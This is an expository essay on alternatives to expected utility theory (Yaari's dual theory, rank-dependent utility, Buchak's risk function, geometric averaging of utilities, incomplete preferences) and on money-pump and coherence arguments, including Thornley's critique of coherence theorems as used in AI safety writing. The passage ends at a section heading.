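For the even chance of 50 or 100, the dual agent counts 50 in full and adds a quarter of the remaining 50. The square-root agent averages the square roots, 7.07 and 10, and squares the result. This agent is most cautious near zero, where the square-root curve is steepest, and a gamble that pays at least 50 avoids that part of the curve. The dual agent's caution depends only on the gap between the prizes.

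No other utility function would make the two agree. An expected-utility agent's answers for gambles between 0 and 100 determine its whole utility function over that range, and the answers in the first three rows match the square root. If an agent follows that pattern for every p but sells the even chance of 50 or 100 for 65, no expected-utility function can represent its preferences.

The p² agent violates the independence axiom. To this agent, a sure 25 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. Suppose it gets whichever of the two it chooses only if another coin lands heads, and gets 100 if the coin lands tails. By independence, it should still be indifferent. But choosing the sure 25 now gives it an even chance of 25 or 100, which it values at 43.75, while choosing the gamble gives it a 75% chance of 100, which it values at 56.25.

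Yaari replaced this axiom with one about mixing payments. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure 25 and a bet that pays 0 on heads and 100 on tails. If we halve every payment and then add 50, the new bet pays 50 on heads and 100 on tails, and the agent must be indifferent between it and a sure 62.5, the figure in the table. *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (2023) notes that the two theories otherwise share their axioms.

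The new axiom needs a restriction, and *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) states it for payments that are "comonotonic", meaning that they never move in opposite directions. To see why, suppose we combine half of the original bet with half of a second bet that pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails. The total is a sure 50. If we instead combine half of the sure 25 with half of the second bet, we get a gamble that pays 62.5 on heads and 12.5 on tails, which the p² agent values at 25. The second bet cancels the risk in the original bet but adds risk to the sure sum, so the agent has good reason not to treat the two mixtures alike.

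Because its utility for money is linear, the dual agent invests oddly, staking everything or nothing in the following bets. Suppose it has 100 units and can stake any part of them on a fair coin. It loses the stake on tails and makes a profit of four times the stake on heads. Each unit staked adds −1 + ¼ × 5 = 0.25 to the value, so the agent stakes everything. If the profit were only twice the stake, each unit would subtract 0.25 and the agent would stake nothing. The square-root agent would stake 75 units in the first case and 50 in the second.

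The two agents also treat small risks differently. The square-root agent with 100 units would pay about 0.25 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10, and about 0.0025 if the stake were 1. The dual agent would pay 5 and 0.5 for the same gambles. Epstein, in *Behavior under risk*, calls the second pattern first-order risk aversion, meaning that the risk premium for small gambles shrinks in proportion to the stake, not to its square. The dual agent therefore stays averse to risks however small they are, while expected-utility agents with smooth utility functions become almost neutral towards small enough risks.

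### Bending both utility and probability

Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues against transforming each prize's own probability without ranking the prizes. If each probability is squared, an even chance of 100 or 101 is worth ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101 = 50.25, so the agent would prefer a sure 60 to a gamble that pays at least 100. Under the ranked formula, the gamble is worth 100.25.

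Wakker credits the ranked method to John Quiggin. Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, published it five years before Yaari's article, and his version also lets the utility of money be curved:

u(x₁) + w(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Economists now call this rank-dependent utility. Setting u(x) = x gives Yaari's theory, and setting w(p) = p gives expected utility. *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) settled some mathematical questions about Quiggin's axioms by making a minor change to them. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) axiomatises an extension to events whose probabilities the agent doesn't know. When the agent does know the probabilities, the extension reduces to Quiggin's formula.

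When the utility and weighting functions can both vary, an agent can have a square-root utility function and also weight each probability p as p². It would value an even chance of 0 or 100 at 6.25, because both functions make it more cautious. An observer who assumed the agent did not weight probabilities would wrongly infer from its choices over gambles between 0 and 100 that its utility function was the fourth root of x.

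### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same formula but derives the probabilities from the agent's own preferences. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a "risk function" r takes the place of w. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates it with a choice between a stable job of utility 4 and a start-up:

- a 20% chance of utility 1
- a 50% chance of utility 4
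- a 29% chance of utility 6
- a 1% chance of utility 7

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility agent narrowly prefers it. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10, and the agent takes the stable job. With r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88.

Preferences that satisfy Buchak's axioms determine an agent's probabilities and risk function uniquely, and its utility function up to a choice of zero and unit. The axioms are weaker than those of expected utility. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak uses bets on a coin to illustrate preferences that her axioms allow but expected utility forbids. The last column of the table gives the bets' values for an agent that has linear utility, thinks the coin is fair, and has r(½) = ⅓. These values reproduce the whole pattern of preferences.

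| First bet (heads, tails) | Second bet (heads, tails) | The agent's preference | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 150 | 0, 170 | Indifferent | 56.7 and 56.7 |
| 110, 150 | 100, 170 | Indifferent | 123.3 and 123.3 |
| 10, 50 | 0, 70 | Indifferent | 23.3 and 23.3 |
| 110, 50 | 100, 70 | Prefers the second | 70 and 80 |

Expected utility rules out these preferences. In the first two rows, an extra 10 on heads makes up for the same loss on tails, whether the 10 is added to 0 or to 100, so under expected utility the two additions must be worth the same. In the third row, going from 0 to 10 on heads makes up for a drop from 70 to 50 on tails. Going from 100 to 110 should also make up for that drop, but in the fourth row it doesn't.

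The agent can reasonably treat the fourth row differently because heads is the worse result in the first three rows, where the extra 10 raises the least the agent can end up with. In the fourth row, the trade adds 10 to the better result and takes 20 from the worse. Expected utility requires trade-offs to reveal the same differences in value across all bets. Buchak requires this only among bets that rank heads and tails in the same order, and adds a separate axiom to ensure that the agent's probabilities don't change with the prizes. Chew and Wakker weaken Savage's version of independence in a similar way, which allows the choices in the Allais paradox, the best-known laboratory evidence against expected utility.

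### Is caution a kind of diminishing value?

Buchak's philosophical argument starts from two people who prefer $50 to a coin flip for $0 or $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk having nothing. An expected-utility theorist has to give both a curved utility function. Buchak thinks this describes Alice correctly but misrepresents Bob.

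Buchak sees decisions as choosing means to ends. An agent has to judge how much it values each end and how likely each act is to bring it about. But these judgments don't settle whether to secure something moderately good or try for something much better. Two people could agree on all the values and probabilities and still disagree about which to do. Expected utility theory requires agents to weight each possible gain by its probability, whereas Buchak lets the agent decide how to weight them.

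Orthodox theorists reply that a utility function represents preferences without implying anything about what explains them (Okasha 2011, *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*). On their view, a concave utility curve and a risk-averse pattern of choice are the same thing.

That reply makes it hard to describe how Alice and Bob differ, but an expected-utility theorist can still separate value from caution, as Dyer and Sarin did. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) do this by measuring the value of money in units of an imaginary second good. Let f(m) be the amount of the second good that is worth as much to the agent as m units of money when nothing is uncertain. They assume that the agent's choices between money gambles never depend on how much of the second good it has. Utility must then equal g(f(m)), where g is either linear or exponential. The curvature of f measures diminishing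 value, and g measures the agent's attitude to risk.

So Buchak's distinction doesn't by itself require a new theory, since Bob could be an expected-utility agent with a linear f and an exponential g. But Alaoui and Penta's version makes different predictions from Buchak's. If Bob values an even chance of $0 or $100 at $25, exponential utility implies that he values an even chance of $0 or $200 at only about $28, while linear utility with a risk function of p² implies that he values it at $50. If his answer is close to $50, Alaoui and Penta's account of him fails.

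### Putting the risk into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility could instead change what counts as an outcome. Winning nothing from a flip that might have paid 100 could be worse than having nothing without a flip, because the agent is disappointed or knows it took a chance and lost. If those are different outcomes, they can have different utilities.

For even bets, this is easy to do for the agent with linear utility and weight p², which values each bet at the average prize minus a quarter of the gap between the prizes. If we set each outcome's utility to its prize minus a quarter of the gap, the agent maximises expected utility. In the flip for 0 or 100, the outcomes have utilities of −25 and 75, which average 25. In the flip for 50 or 100, they have utilities of 37.5 and 87.5, which average 62.5.

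Pettigrew argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020) that redescription can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. One motive for wanting this, given in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), is that if an agent departs from expected utility, its preferences among acts don't line up with its estimates of their value.

Including features of a gamble in its outcomes creates a problem for the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires the agent to rank every lottery over those outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. Nobody can be certain of getting "0 from a flip that might have paid 100", because if 0 were certain, the flip could not have paid 100. The strategy also threatens to make the axioms empty, because if any feature of a gamble can go into its outcomes, no pattern of choices violates them.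 In *Weighing Goods*, Broome responded by distinguishing two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other.

Redescribing the outcomes is convincing when the risk changes the outcomes themselves. An agent that feels worse about losing a gamble than about never having had the money faces a different outcome when it loses. Bob may not feel this way, but may instead care about how prizes are spread across the possibilities, which isn't a feature of any single possibility. Buchak argues in her book that her theory isn't expected utility with more complicated outcomes. She seems to be right about how agents like Bob reason, though whether they reason well is a separate question.

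### Averaging several expected utilities

The p² agent dislikes randomizing between options it finds equally good. It values a sure 25 the same as a coin flip for 0 or 100, but if a second coin decided which of the two it got, it would value the combined lottery at only 18.75. Some theories drop independence but still rule out this preference. Epstein describes a family of them that keeps "betweenness", which requires a mixture of two equally good lotteries to be exactly as good as either. Under these theories, the lines joining equally good lotteries in the triangle of three-outcome lotteries are straight, as under expected utility, but need not be parallel.

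Other agents may positively want to randomise. Scott Garrabrant proposes a formula for them that uses several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1. Take the ordinary expectation of each function, then the geometric average of the results:

score of a lottery = E[U₁]^w₁ × E[U₂]^w₂ × …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Suppose there are two functions with equal weights, and two options, A and B. The first function gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, and the second does the reverse. Choosing either option for certain scores √(1 × 0) = 0. A coin flip between them gives each function an expectation of ½, so it scores √(½ × ½) = 0.5. More generally, choosing A with probability q and B otherwise scores √(q(1 − q)), which is highest at q = ½.

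No expected-utility agent could prefer the coin flip to both A and B, because the flip's value would have to lie between theirs. Garrabrant's agent violates independence but satisfies the other axioms. The order of the averages matters, because taking the geometric average within each outcome first would give A, B and the coin flip values of zero each.

The functions could belong to different people. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband, more strongly, prefers Boston. He also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would like even more. Suppose her utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, his are 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and they score each plan by the geometric mean of their expected utilities. Without California, Boston scores 0.35 and Atlanta 0.28, so they choose Boston. With the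 80% chance of California, choosing Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.63 and choosing Boston scores 0.59, so they choose Atlanta. The husband already does well in expectation, so the couple favours the wife if he doesn't get the job.

Independence implies that the chance of going to California should make no difference, since the couple would go there under either plan. But in the example, their preference looks like ordinary fairness. Epstein also gives group preferences as a reason to expect utility that isn't linear in the probabilities, even when every member of the group maximises expected utility. Whether outsiders could exploit the couple depends partly on whether the couple sticks to its plan after the job falls through.

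The couple's score is a geometric average, so it depends on where each person's zero is set. Adding 2 to all the wife's utilities, for example, would make Boston the couple's choice even with the 80% chance of California. One option is to set each person's zero at the utility they would get if the couple failed to agree.

### Sets of utility functions

An agent's preferences can also satisfy independence but not completeness. Someone choosing between two careers, for example, may find neither at least as good as the other. Robert Aumann showed in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that such an agent can still have a utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent prefers it. The function doesn't fully represent the agent's preferences, though, because it also ranks lotteries that the agent can't compare.

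*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) gives a full representation of incomplete preferences using a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. These preferences still satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which has the higher expected utility under any of the functions.

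Under the two functions that gave A utilities of 1 and 0, and B utilities of 0 and 1, the agent can't compare A with B, or either of them with a coin flip between them. If A is improved slightly, so that its utilities are 1.1 and 0, the agent prefers the improved A to the original but still can't compare it with B. This distinguishes a gap in preferences from indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require it to prefer the improved A to B.

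The set could contain both a linear and a square-root utility function for money. An even chance of 0 or 100 is worth a sure 50 under the linear function and a sure 25 under the square root. The agent prefers any sure sum above 50 to the gamble, and prefers the gamble to any sure sum below 25. Between those amounts it has no preference, so the question of whether its utility is linear or concave has no single answer.

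John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019), on LessWrong, treats each function as a subagent with a veto. The agent makes a trade only if no subagent loses by it. An agent that starts with A therefore keeps A, and an otherwise identical agent that starts with B keeps B. Wentworth's example is a market, where the traders have their own goals and what the market does can depend on who started with what. The representation doesn't specify how an agent that starts with neither A nor B chooses between them, so it needs another rule for that case, such as Garrabrant's geometric average.

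### Utility attached to events

All of these theories start with outcomes and build up to lotteries. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), for which Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem, assigns utility to events instead. An event is anything that could be true, such as "it rains" or "I win a prize". Its utility is the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by the probability of each given the event. As Buchak notes, every outcome in this theory is a gamble over other outcomes, so the theory doesn't need final outcomes.

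The theory drops the assumption that an agent can rank every possible lottery, including combinations of prizes and probabilities that it believes could never occur. It can represent an agent that prefers rain to snow and has never considered a complete description of the world in which either happens. It doesn't allow an agent to prefer randomising between A and B to both A and B themselves, because the utility of an event that could come true in two ways always lies between the utilities of those two ways.

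Abram Demski defends this approach in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He accepts that a rational agent has coherent expectations of value, but denies that it must calculate them from a utility function over complete worlds. For example, an agent might want a button to be pressed at some point in an endless future. If the button is never pressed, no finite stretch of history will show this, so the agent could never compute that world's utility by watching it unfold. It can still have an expectation about the event "someone presses the button" and revise it as evidence comes in.

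The theorem's drawback is that it guarantees a weaker form of uniqueness. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an agent's preferences determine its utility function except for the zero and unit, whereas in Jeffrey's they may leave both the probabilities and the shape of the utility function undetermined. Suppose an agent will win 0, 50 or 100 units, and we know only how it ranks events such as "I win 0 or 100" and "I win at least 50". Each row of the table represents the same ranking.

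| Probabilities of 0, 50 and 100 | Utilities of 0, 50 and 100 | Shape of utility |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 50, 100 | Linear |
| ⅙, ⅓, ½ | 0, 50, 66.7 | Concave |
| ½, ⅓, ⅙ | 0, 50, 200 | Convex |

In every row, "I win 0 or 100" has a utility of 50, the same as winning 50. In the second row, for example, 100 is three times as likely as 0, which makes up for its lower utility.

The other rows come from multiplying each probability P in the first row by cV + d, where V is the utility, and dividing the utility by the same factor. The second row uses c = 0.01 and d = 0.5, and the third uses c = −0.01 and d = 1.5. The factor must be positive everywhere and average 1, so that the new probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Because the factor cancels when probability is multiplied by utility, an event with utility V gets the new utility V/(cV + d). When d is positive, the new utility rises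 with V, so the ranking of events stays the same.

If utility is unbounded both above and below, the factor can be positive everywhere only when c is zero, so the usual uniqueness returns. If an agent's utility is bounded, we need evidence about its beliefs to determine the shape of the curve. If the agent independently tells us that it considers the three prizes equally likely, only the linear row remains possible.

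## Whether a curved utility function can be exploited

Agents that weight probabilities, or average several expected utilities, can have preferences that no expected-utility function matches. One way to argue that they are mistaken is to show that someone could take their money and give them nothing in return. People sometimes suspect that curved utility functions have the same weakness, because a risk-averse agent pays insurers more, on average, than it gets back.

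### A money pump against violations of independence

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean who knows this charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. This is a money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain.

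The dean's scheme fails against someone who knows all three offers in advance, because that person would take the first swap and refuse the second. Gustafsson therefore asks for money pumps that work even against such an agent.

His pump against independence works on any agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The agent that has linear utility and weights each probability p as p² has such preferences. Let A be a sure 26 units, B an even chance of 0 or 100, and C a sure 100. The agent values B at 25, so it prefers A. If a coin toss decides between B and C, the agent has a 75% chance of 100, which it values at 56.25. If the coin toss decides between A and C, the agent has an even chance of 26 or 100, which it values at 44.5.

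The agent starts out holding the mixture of B and C, and the exploiter makes up to two offers:

1. Before the coin toss, the exploiter offers to go away for a fee of 1 unit. If the agent pays, it keeps its mixture, less 1 unit whatever happens.
2. If the agent refuses, the exploiter tosses the coin. On tails, the agent gets C and the dealings end. On heads, the agent holds B, and the exploiter offers to swap it for A.

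At the second choice, the agent would take A, because 26 is more than 25. It knows this at the first choice, so refusing to pay the fee means accepting an even chance of 26 or 100, worth 44.5. Paying leaves it with the original mixture less 1 unit, worth 55.25, so it pays. It would have paid any fee below 11.75. If it had turned down both offers, it would have kept the whole mixture and been 1 unit better off however the coins landed.

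The argument depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Without this principle, the agent could refuse A after heads because of what might have happened on tails. The argument doesn't require the agent to trust its own judgment after making an irrational choice, because the fee comes first and paying it ends the dealings.

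This pump works only on agents whose preference reverses. The usual independence axiom also rules out preferring A to B while being indifferent between the two mixtures. Gustafsson handles that case by making A worse, but so slightly that the agent still prefers it to B. The agent then prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing the worsened A, so its preference reverses and the same pump works. This assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that making one prize in a mixture worse makes the whole mixture worse.

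He also describes a money pump that exploits the preferences in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides which pair such a person gets their less preferred lottery from, and an exploiter then offers to swap it for the other lottery in that pair for two cents. The person would accept either swap. But the overall chances of $5 million, $1 million and nothing are the same with the swaps as without them, so the person loses two cents for nothing. Someone who foresees this would pay one cent at the start to avoid being offered the swaps.

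### Why the shape of the curve makes no difference

Suppose an expected-utility agent is choosing between two plans that differ only in what it does if a coin lands heads. The expected utility of each plan is

½ × (expected utility after heads) + ½ × (expected utility after tails)

The second term is the same for both plans, so the agent prefers at the start whichever plan it will prefer after heads. The same holds for any chance of heads above zero and at every later choice, so the agent never wants to pay to prevent a choice it foresees making. This reasoning does not depend on the shape of the utility function.

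The square-root agent, for example, also values B at 25 and the mixture of B and C at 56.25. Like the p² agent, it would swap B for A after heads. But the square-root agent values an even chance of 26 or 100 at 57.0, so the later offer improves its position and it won't pay to avoid it. B is worth 50 to an agent with linear utility and 70.7 to one whose utility is the square of its wealth. Both would refuse A after heads, so the later offer makes no difference to them and they wouldn't pay to avoid it either.

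An expected-utility agent can't be led through a circle of swaps like the academic, because each swap would have to raise its expected utility and the last would have to return it to where it began. Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* proves that an agent with complete, consistent and continuous preferences is immune to such circles if and only if its preferences are transitive. Transitivity doesn't prevent every money pump, though. The p² agent has transitive preferences, since it assigns every lottery a sum of money, and it still pays the fee.

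These results apply to an agent that considers its whole sequence of choices. An agent that decides on each gamble separately can accept gambles that together guarantee a loss if its utility function is curved, unless the curve is exponential. Infinite sequences of bets raise further problems.

### Insurance

Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has 200 units and an even chance of losing 100 of them. Its certainty equivalent is the geometric mean of 100 and 200, about 141.4. The agent will therefore pay up to 58.6 for full insurance, although the average loss is 50. An insurer with many such customers, whose losses are independent, could earn an average of up to 8.6 from each.

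In *Weird Things About Money*, Abram Demski raises and then withdraws an argument that agents with curved utility functions can be exploited. Risk-averse agents pay less risk-averse ones for insurance, and risk-seeking agents pay to gamble, so a market might seem to gradually favour agents with linear utility. He withdraws the argument because, over a long run of reinvested bets, the agents most likely to end up with most of the money are those who bet as if their utility were logarithmic, even though they pay for insurance. A reader of the essay objected more simply that a premium buys stability and is not a money pump that somebody can run as often as they like.

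The insurer can't use the agent as a money pump. After buying cover for 58.6, the agent has 141.4 for certain and no risk left to insure. It would ask for at least 58.6 to take the same risk back, so the insurer can't profit by buying the policy back and selling it again. Buying cover isn't a dominated choice either, meaning one that another available choice beats whatever happens. If the agent pays 55 for cover, it ends up with 145. Without cover it would have had 200 or 100, which is better in one case and worse in the other. The agent prefers the sure 145, and the insurer makes money by providing it.

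If the agent faces a new risk next year, it will buy cover again, and over a lifetime its premiums may come to far more than its claims. It therefore has a reason to look for a cheaper insurer. If one offered cover for 50, the agent would pay no more than that to remove the risk any other way. Its choices about this risk would look like those of an agent with linear utility, although its utility function would still be logarithmic.

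Risk-seeking agents can do much worse. The agent with squared utility would keep staking all its wealth on favourable bets, and even on some unfavourable ones, until it was almost certainly ruined. It would stake 100 units on a fair coin toss that returns 142 for a win and nothing for a loss, although the bet loses 29 units on average. But its loss is never certain, because after any finite number of bets there is some chance that it has won them all and is richer than if it had not bet.

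Demski concludes that logarithmic utility for money is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms because it only re-scales money, and that the axioms forbid risk aversion only when an agent values a gamble outside the range of its prizes. The first point is correct, but the second understates what the axioms forbid, because the p² agent never values a gamble outside that range and can still be money-pumped.

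### Where linear utility does matter

Some arguments about exploitation assume that each extra unit of money is worth the same to the agent. The best-known are Dutch-book arguments, which are meant to show that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for 1.20 and pay out 1, so the buyer loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. The buyer can avoid losses like this only if the two prices add up to 1, as the probabilities of rain and no rain do.

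The argument infers beliefs from prices by assuming that people value the stakes linearly, so that the price of a ticket equals the buyer's probability. It also assumes that someone who would accept each of two bets alone would accept both together. Demski notes that the money in these arguments behaves much like utility, and that the arguments usually allow unlimited debt. Measuring stakes in units of an agent's own utility always satisfies the first assumption for that agent. This doesn't imply that any actual currency has constant value to the agent, or that the same units would work for anyone else.

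Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility will have 100 units if it rains and 200 if it doesn't, and considers the two equally likely. An extra unit adds about 1/100 to its utility if it rains and about 1/200 if it doesn't. The value of a small ticket depends on the probability of winning multiplied by the marginal utility of money if it wins:

- rain: ½ × 1/100 = 0.005
- no rain: ½ × 1/200 = 0.0025

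Dividing each figure by their total gives betting odds of ⅔ and ⅓. The agent thinks the chance of rain is 50%, but it will pay up to about 0.67 for a small ticket that pays 1 if it rains, because it will need the money more if it rains. The two prices add up to 1, so a bookmaker can't make a certain profit. But someone who inferred the agent's beliefs from its bets would get them wrong.

With larger tickets, the prices the agent would pay for each ticket alone no longer add up to the payout. This agent is in the same position as the insurance customer, with rain as the event that costs it 100, so it will pay up to 58.6 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. It will pay only 26.8 for a ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sold both tickets at these prices would collect 85.4 and pay out 100 whatever the weather, losing 14.6, even though the prices look incoherent if one assumes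 that prices must be probabilities. If the agent bought the rain ticket first, its wealth would no longer depend on the weather, and it would then pay 41.4 for the other ticket. The bookmaker would collect exactly 100 and break even.

The agent's odds also change as it trades. If it can buy any number of small rain tickets at 0.50 each, it will buy 100 of them. It then has 150 units whether or not it rains, so an extra unit is worth the same to it in both cases. Its odds on rain therefore fall to ½, matching its beliefs.

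### Coherence as the absence of arbitrage

Financial economists call the agent's odds of ⅔ and ⅓ risk-neutral probabilities, because an agent with linear utility and those beliefs would offer the same odds on small bets. In *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) treat these as the probabilities that can be observed in an economy. They regard personal probabilities and utilities as inseparable and to some extent indeterminate.

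Coherence then means that there is no arbitrage, which is a set of trades from which an outsider could profit without risk. *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, a summary of Robert Nau's 2025 book on the subject, traces the numbers in decision theory to a theorem about separating sets of points with a plane. In a simple betting problem, if no combination of the bets an agent accepts loses money in every case, there must be a set of probabilities under which none of those bets loses money on average. For the agent with more to lose in the rain, these are its risk-neutral probabilities, which differ from its beliefs.

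Nau and McCardle apply the principle to whole markets, where it is harder to satisfy than for one agent. Suppose the agent has a neighbour with linear utility who also thinks rain is 50% likely. The neighbour will sell a small rain ticket for 0.51 and the agent will buy one for 0.65, so a middleman can buy from one, sell to the other and keep 0.14 whatever the weather. Neither the agent nor the neighbour has violated any axiom, and both prefer having made the trade. They could have kept the middleman's profit by trading directly, and if they had traded until their odds agreed, no arbitrage would have remained. Nau and McCardle suggest that people in a market can look as if they are deliberately optimising when they have only adapted to it.

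Nau's *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games* extends the idea to games, where an observer who sees the bets of risk-averse players again learns only their risk-neutral probabilities. Nau (2025) makes the absence of arbitrage the most basic axiom of rationality for individuals, small groups of competitors and markets. On any of these accounts, a curved utility function is acceptable, and its main effect is to make beliefs harder to infer from bets.

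### The married couple

The couple deciding where to live are easier to exploit. They preferred Boston to Atlanta, but with an 80% chance of a job in California, they preferred Atlanta as the fallback. Garrabrant considers how someone might make a Dutch book against them. They first choose the policy "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta". The job falls through, and somebody offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they accept, they end up in Boston with a penny less than if they had chosen Boston as the fallback.

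A couple who foresaw this offer would lose money to Gustafsson's pump instead. Knowing they would later switch to Boston, they would pay a penny at the start to make the Atlanta plan binding, and they would lose that penny even if the job came through.

Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't take the offer, because they don't want to move to Boston. They still think Atlanta is the fair choice, so they stick to the policy they chose before they knew how things would turn out. Garrabrant thinks they should do this even if they never made a plan. If the job offer disappeared overnight, they could ask which fallback they would have chosen beforehand and move there.

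This saves the penny, but the couple can't choose between the cities without knowing how likely the California job was. With the utilities given earlier, Atlanta is the better fallback if the chance of the job was above one in nine, and Boston if it was below. Two couples with identical tastes and options could therefore choose different cities because one had a 12% chance of the job and the other a 10% chance, even though neither got it. If the husband and wife remember the odds differently, they may be unable to agree on a city.

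Another objection is that the husband could compensate his wife for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant agrees that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities. He chose a large decision for his example because one spouse might not be able to compensate the other for it.

Gustafsson rejects the general strategy of keeping to a plan that one would otherwise abandon. He argues that following a plan is irrational if the agent prefers, all things considered, to deviate from it. He also argues that if the agent has to change its preferences to escape a money pump, something was wrong with the original ones. If the agent simply cares about keeping to its plans, he sees no reason why a past decision should matter once the circumstances that justified it are gone.

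These objections are stronger against the p² agent than against the couple. To avoid the fee, the p² agent would have to keep a gamble worth 25 to it when it could have a sure 26, only because the coin might have landed tails. The couple has an understandable reason to care about what might have happened, because a person who had a good chance at something has been treated differently from one who had none. Gustafsson would count this difference as part of the outcome. He discusses a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and argues that getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. If going to Atlanta after losing a chance of California is likewise a different outcome from going to Atlanta without having had that chance, the couple doesn't violate independence.

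### Whether coherence theorems exist

Writers on AI safety have used exploitation to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility. They argue that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to make dominated choices, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't make such choices.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but they aren't about dominated choices. Dutch-book arguments and Cox's theorem, which derives probabilities from rules for consistent reasoning, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics is about dominated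 policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify the axioms themselves, and they rely on assumptions about how agents behave in a sequence of choices.

Thornley focuses on completeness. The agent with both a linear and a square-root utility function, which prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher, can't compare an even chance of 0 or 100 with any sure sum between 25 and 50. Suppose it has a sure 45, swaps it for the gamble, and then swaps the gamble for a sure 30. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost 15 units. Its preferences don't require either swap, though, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing an option when it has already turned down one it prefers. It would then refuse the 30 and keep the gamble, because it has already given up 45.

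Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out Y for being worse than X when the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that thinks ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

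Gustafsson considers a similar policy, of following a plan unless one prefers not to. He sees nothing irrational in breaking it, because once the 45 is gone, the agent has no preference between the gamble and the 30 and so may take either. But Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced agents will do. An agent can have good reason to adopt a policy that protects it from losses and has no downside, whether or not rationality requires it.

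One critic replied to Thornley with a short theorem of his own about agents that will pay some amount, positive or negative, to move between any two states of the world. If such an agent can't be pumped, its payments can't lead it through a cycle of states back to where it started. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than expected utility requires. The critic also thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd, because every theorem has conditions and an informal summary needn't list them all. By the end, they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Another reader suggested that an agent with a gap in its preferences would sometimes do better by filling the gap in advance, and might therefore pay for the chance to do so.

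Thornley also doubts the money pumps for the other axioms, arguing that Gustafsson's versions assume completeness. The pump for the strong form of independence does, but the one against outright reversals doesn't. An agent that prefers a sure 26 to the gamble, but reverses that preference when a coin flip might give it 100 instead, will pay the fee even if its other preferences are incomplete.

Thornley's argument is stronger for continuity. Gustafsson describes a rule that, like Harwood's repaired geometric average, compares options first by their chance of the worst outcome. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and no money pump can make an agent that follows it lose for certain. But the agent will pay a fixed sum to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst outcome.

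## Many gambles taken together

An expected-utility agent can avoid exploitation if it considers all its choices together. An agent that applies a curved utility function to each choice separately can end up with a combined outcome that is bad by its own standards.

### Lives saved one choice at a time

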